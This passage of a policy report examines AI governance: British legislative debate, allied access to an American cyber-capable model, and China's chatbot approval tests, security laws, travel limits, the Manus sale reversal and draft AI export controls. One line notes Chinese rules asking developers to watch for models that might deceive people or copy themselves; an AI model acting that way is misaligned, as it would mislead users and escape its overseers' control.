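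He will need the agreement of governments that recently endorsed a much looser arrangement. In September all the G20's members, including China and Russia, backed an American proposal that favours existing regulators over new ones for AI (TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026)). Independent checks on developers are compatible with that proposal if existing bodies carry them out. The compact's outline does not specify which governments' experts could see an unreleased American model, the point in dispute that September.

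Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. His government had already refused to back a ban on superintelligence that more than 70 MPs and peers had requested (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Britain alone has little power over companies based elsewhere, and a strict national law might only lead them to release their models in Britain last.

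Two weeks earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of MPs from three parties, had argued for both legislation and an international convention. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report, identifies ten gaps in British safety rules, including the lack of any legal power to see a model before release, to require incident reports or to halt a deployment. The committee has the better argument, at least on incident reports. California already requires them and New York will from January, and a developer that has written a report for New York could send a copy to London. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contains a 24-hour reporting rule, but it covers serious attacks on essential services, not accidents inside an AI company.

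### How tightly to hold access

American officials have a sound reason for wanting access before allies. A model that finds flaws in widely used software will also find them in American networks, and each additional organisation with the model is another that a spy might compromise. The worry about the Korean company shows that this risk extends to allies. If an American model helped someone attack a hospital, voters would blame the American government rather than the ally that let the model leak.

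Von der Leyen's point about connected systems weakens the case for making allies wait long. An American bank is not safe if thieves can reach it through a partner in Frankfurt, and much of the software that needs repair is the same in both countries. The risk also depends on the kind of access. Allied testers who use a model online, under supervision, do not hold its weights, so they cannot lose them. AISI had been testing Mythos Preview since the spring, and the official who explained the September request cited the order in which governments should secure their systems, not leaks from Britain.

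A long delay also does not keep the ability out of foreign hands. The AI Security Institute found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier at hacking. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An ally that cannot get Mythos and the attackers it faces can both wait and download a Chinese substitute. Defenders most need the American model in the months before that substitute is available.

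A short American review followed by a fixed date for allied testers to get access would address most of the concerns on both sides. Washington could promise AISI and a few comparable bodies access halfway through the 30 days that the June order allows American agencies, which would leave time for a second opinion before release. Allies have a much weaker claim to guaranteed access for the general public, because no government can vouch for millions of users. A president could withdraw even the narrower promise unless Congress wrote it into the export-control law.

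## China's security controls on AI companies and researchers

China also has separate civilian and security rules for AI, but its civilian rules reach further than the American ones. A Chinese developer needs the internet regulator's acceptance before offering a chatbot to the public in China, while an American developer can release a model without asking a civilian regulator. The Chinese regulator looks closely at the political content of the chatbot's answers. China's security measures are more like those of the United States. In 2026 officials cancelled an American company's purchase in a one-sentence decision, and they reportedly made leading researchers ask permission to travel.

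### What a public chatbot has to pass

China's basic civilian rules for generative AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must keep out content that calls for overthrowing the socialist system or splitting the country, guard against discrimination, and respect privacy and copyright. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any general chatbot could, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

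The company tests its own model and gives the results to the CAC's provincial office, which runs further tests before national officials decide. The CAC publishes a list of the services it has accepted. By its own count, 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

Under the 2024 test rules, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a company's staff must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. They must also write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, from subversion to commercial secrets, and put a random 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must pass. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set of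 permitted ones on subjects such as Chinese history and the political system, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive. The rules also direct companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but set no pass mark for these dangers.

A national standard replaced this document in November 2025 and gives more detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. The translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely.

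The 2023 measures do not apply to a company, university or laboratory that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They have no separate military exemption, but an army unit that uses a model internally is already exempt because it is not serving the public. A developer that posts its weights on a foreign website and runs no service in China is also exempt. Officials added the exemption for research after publishing a draft for comment in April 2023, so the civilian consultation changed the rules.

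### The security laws

Several published laws give officials power over AI companies, though the government has announced its use of only some of them:

| Law | What it allows or requires | Known use on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law, revised 2024 | Officials can make scientific and technical information secret, and staff who handle secrets need approval to go abroad | None announced |
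| National Intelligence Law, 2017 | Organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work | None announced |
| Exit and Entry Administration Law, 2012 | Officials can stop citizens from leaving on national-security grounds | Press reports of travel limits, without a named law |
| Technology export regulations | Officials can ban or license the transfer of listed technologies | Registration duty since October 16, 2026 |
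| Foreign investment security review measures, 2021 | Officials can block or reverse a foreign purchase | Order against the sale of Manus, April 27, 2026 |

China's secrets law is broader than American classification. It defines a secret by the harm that disclosure would do to national security and interests, no matter who owns the information. Chinese officials could therefore classify a discovery about encryption at Alibaba much more easily than the NSA could classify one at OpenAI.

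The intelligence law creates a duty to help the intelligence agencies, and foreign critics often cite it as a reason not to trust Chinese AI services with data. Nobody outside the government can tell how often the agencies use the law on AI companies. They are unlikely to announce it when they do, so the empty entries in the table are only weak evidence that they haven't used it.

### Reported limits on travel

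Most of what is known about the travel limits comes from unnamed sources. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* traces the first public case to March 2025, when DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports soon after the company's R1 model surprised American competitors. Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were warning prominent AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The officials feared that researchers would leak technical details, that American firms would buy valuable inventions, or that the US government would detain executives as bargaining chips.

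On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported a wider system, in which people doing strategically important AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval for any trip abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). The government has long used this control on researchers doing sensitive work and on executives of state companies. If the report is right, it has now extended the control to private start-ups. No known published rule defines whose work is important enough to require approval, how long approval takes or how to appeal a refusal.

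On June 1, China published new rules on outbound investment, effective a month later, that restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. These rules apply to companies, whereas the reported approvals would apply to the engineers themselves, even when they go on holiday.

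Keeping DeepSeek's researchers in China can protect knowledge that isn't in the model weights the company gives away. The researchers know how the company prepared its data, which experiments failed and what it plans to train next, and a foreign competitor could learn all of this by hiring them.

### How Beijing reversed the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web, writes code and produces reports for its users. Butterfly Effect, founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. That summer the company laid off staff in China and presented itself as Singaporean, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December Manus said its annualized revenue was more than $100 million. Meta bought Manus on December 29 for about $2 billion.

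In January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would check whether Meta's acquisition of Manus had broken the rules on foreign investment, technology transfer or export controls. Meta replied in March that it had complied with the law and expected a good outcome, Quartz (2026) reports. Two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, have been unable to leave China since March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.

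On April 27, the investment review office in the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. The 2021 measures put the office there, and the commission leads it together with the commerce ministry. The one-sentence decision did not name Meta or give a reason. The law firm O'Melveny notes that it referred to the Manus "project" instead of a legal entity, which suggests that officials cared where the founders and technology came from, not where the company had registered. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a Beijing lawyer's analysis, describes the decision as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase of a Chinese AI company under the 2021 measures.

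Neither company could appeal, since China's Foreign Investment Law makes such decisions final. The office gave no reasons, so outsiders can only guess whether it was worried about the software, the engineers, users' data or the example set for other founders. The order came a few weeks before a planned meeting between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, so it may have been partly a bargaining move.

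Undoing the purchase took more than three months. By June 11 Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product, while Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On August 11 Manus announced that it would be independent again. It told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the day Meta bought the company, citing "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", and gave them until August 23 to save their work. Officials could restore the ownership and delete the files, but they could not erase what Meta's engineers had learned during months of access to the product.

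Before the Manus case, moving to Singapore looked like a way for Chinese founders to sell their companies to American buyers. Buyers now have to consider whether the Chinese government will cancel a sale after they have paid, and founders with family in China risk more than losing the sale price.

### Open weights before October 2026

Chinese developers have mostly published their models' weights, and for years the government encouraged this. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how low prices and open models attract users, whose improvements to the models then attract more. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Open release also suits companies that are short of advanced chips, because foreign customers run the models on their own chips.

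Open weights also have a security benefit at home. An agency that holds a model's weights can run it offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut off its access, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

The drawback of open weights is that rivals can download them too. That mattered less when Chinese models were well behind, but by mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were only months behind closed frontier models at hacking. Moonshot AI still released Kimi K3 with open weights on July 16. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider Kimi K3 or its recent predecessors an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped any of the releases.

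On July 7, 2026, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Trivium China's analysts' note *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing had watched Washington control access to Mythos and wanted a similar power. However, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), heads of Chinese laboratories told visitors at a Shanghai conference that month that nobody was pressing them to close their models.

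### The October export list

The talks led to a proposal published on October 16. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by China's commerce and science ministries, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The public had until November 15 to comment. Transfers of the listed technologies must be registered, starting immediately and continuing until the final list takes effect. This covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use there, and letting a foreigner take control of its owner, which is roughly what happened with Manus. The commerce ministry can also require registration in other cases by sending a notice, similar to the American "is informed" letter.

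The draft would ban the export of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and of AI agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. It would restrict the export of other large models that use more than 10^26 computing operations in training, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter threshold (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). Developers know a model's parameter count before release but not its world ranking, and the draft does not specify which rankings count.

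The proposed controls do not cover online use. A customer in Paris could use a restricted Chinese model through a website or app, because the technology stays in China. The US government's June order against Anthropic stopped this kind of use. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that China prefers to keep research and intellectual property at home and sell access abroad, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

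Models that developers have already published are also exempt, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. But the developer of a new model above the thresholds must now register with the ministry first. On October 22, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained" the right to release models openly and license them overseas (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Neither company had confirmed this when Reuters asked. The official announcement describes only a duty to register, but the word "obtained" in the CCTV-linked post suggests that the companies needed permission.

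By late October, the authorities had not stopped companies from releasing open models, but they had given them less say in the decision. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply of open models without actually cutting it off.

Chinese developers had a more immediate worry about export rules, because many train their best models on American chips in data centres abroad. Researchers asked whether moving a model onto a foreign company's servers counts as an export. If it does, a rule meant to keep technology in China could slow down the Chinese companies developing it.

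### One party, several ministries

The commerce ministry said the October controls would help ensure that AI "remains under human control". Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) had argued in August that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the CAC. On that view, the civilian and security rules are parts of one system. The CAC is also the office of a party commission that Xi chairs. The planning agency that blocked Meta also co-signed the chatbot rules, as did the science ministry, which helped draft the export list. A Chinese company can sue a government agency, but the courts also answer to the party.

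The ministries have different aims despite their shared leadership. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) reported that on July 20, 2026, an industry ministry official celebrated more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the commerce ministry was consulting companies that same month about keeping the best models in China, and that some of them warned tighter controls would slow them down. Xi also praised open source that July while calling for stronger security.

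The October draft's exemptions for online access and published models make it look like a compromise between these aims, though no public record shows which ministry argued for what. The party leadership can overrule any ministry without a new statute. If a Chinese model alarmed officials as Mythos alarmed Washington, they might be able to keep its weights in China just by phoning the developer.
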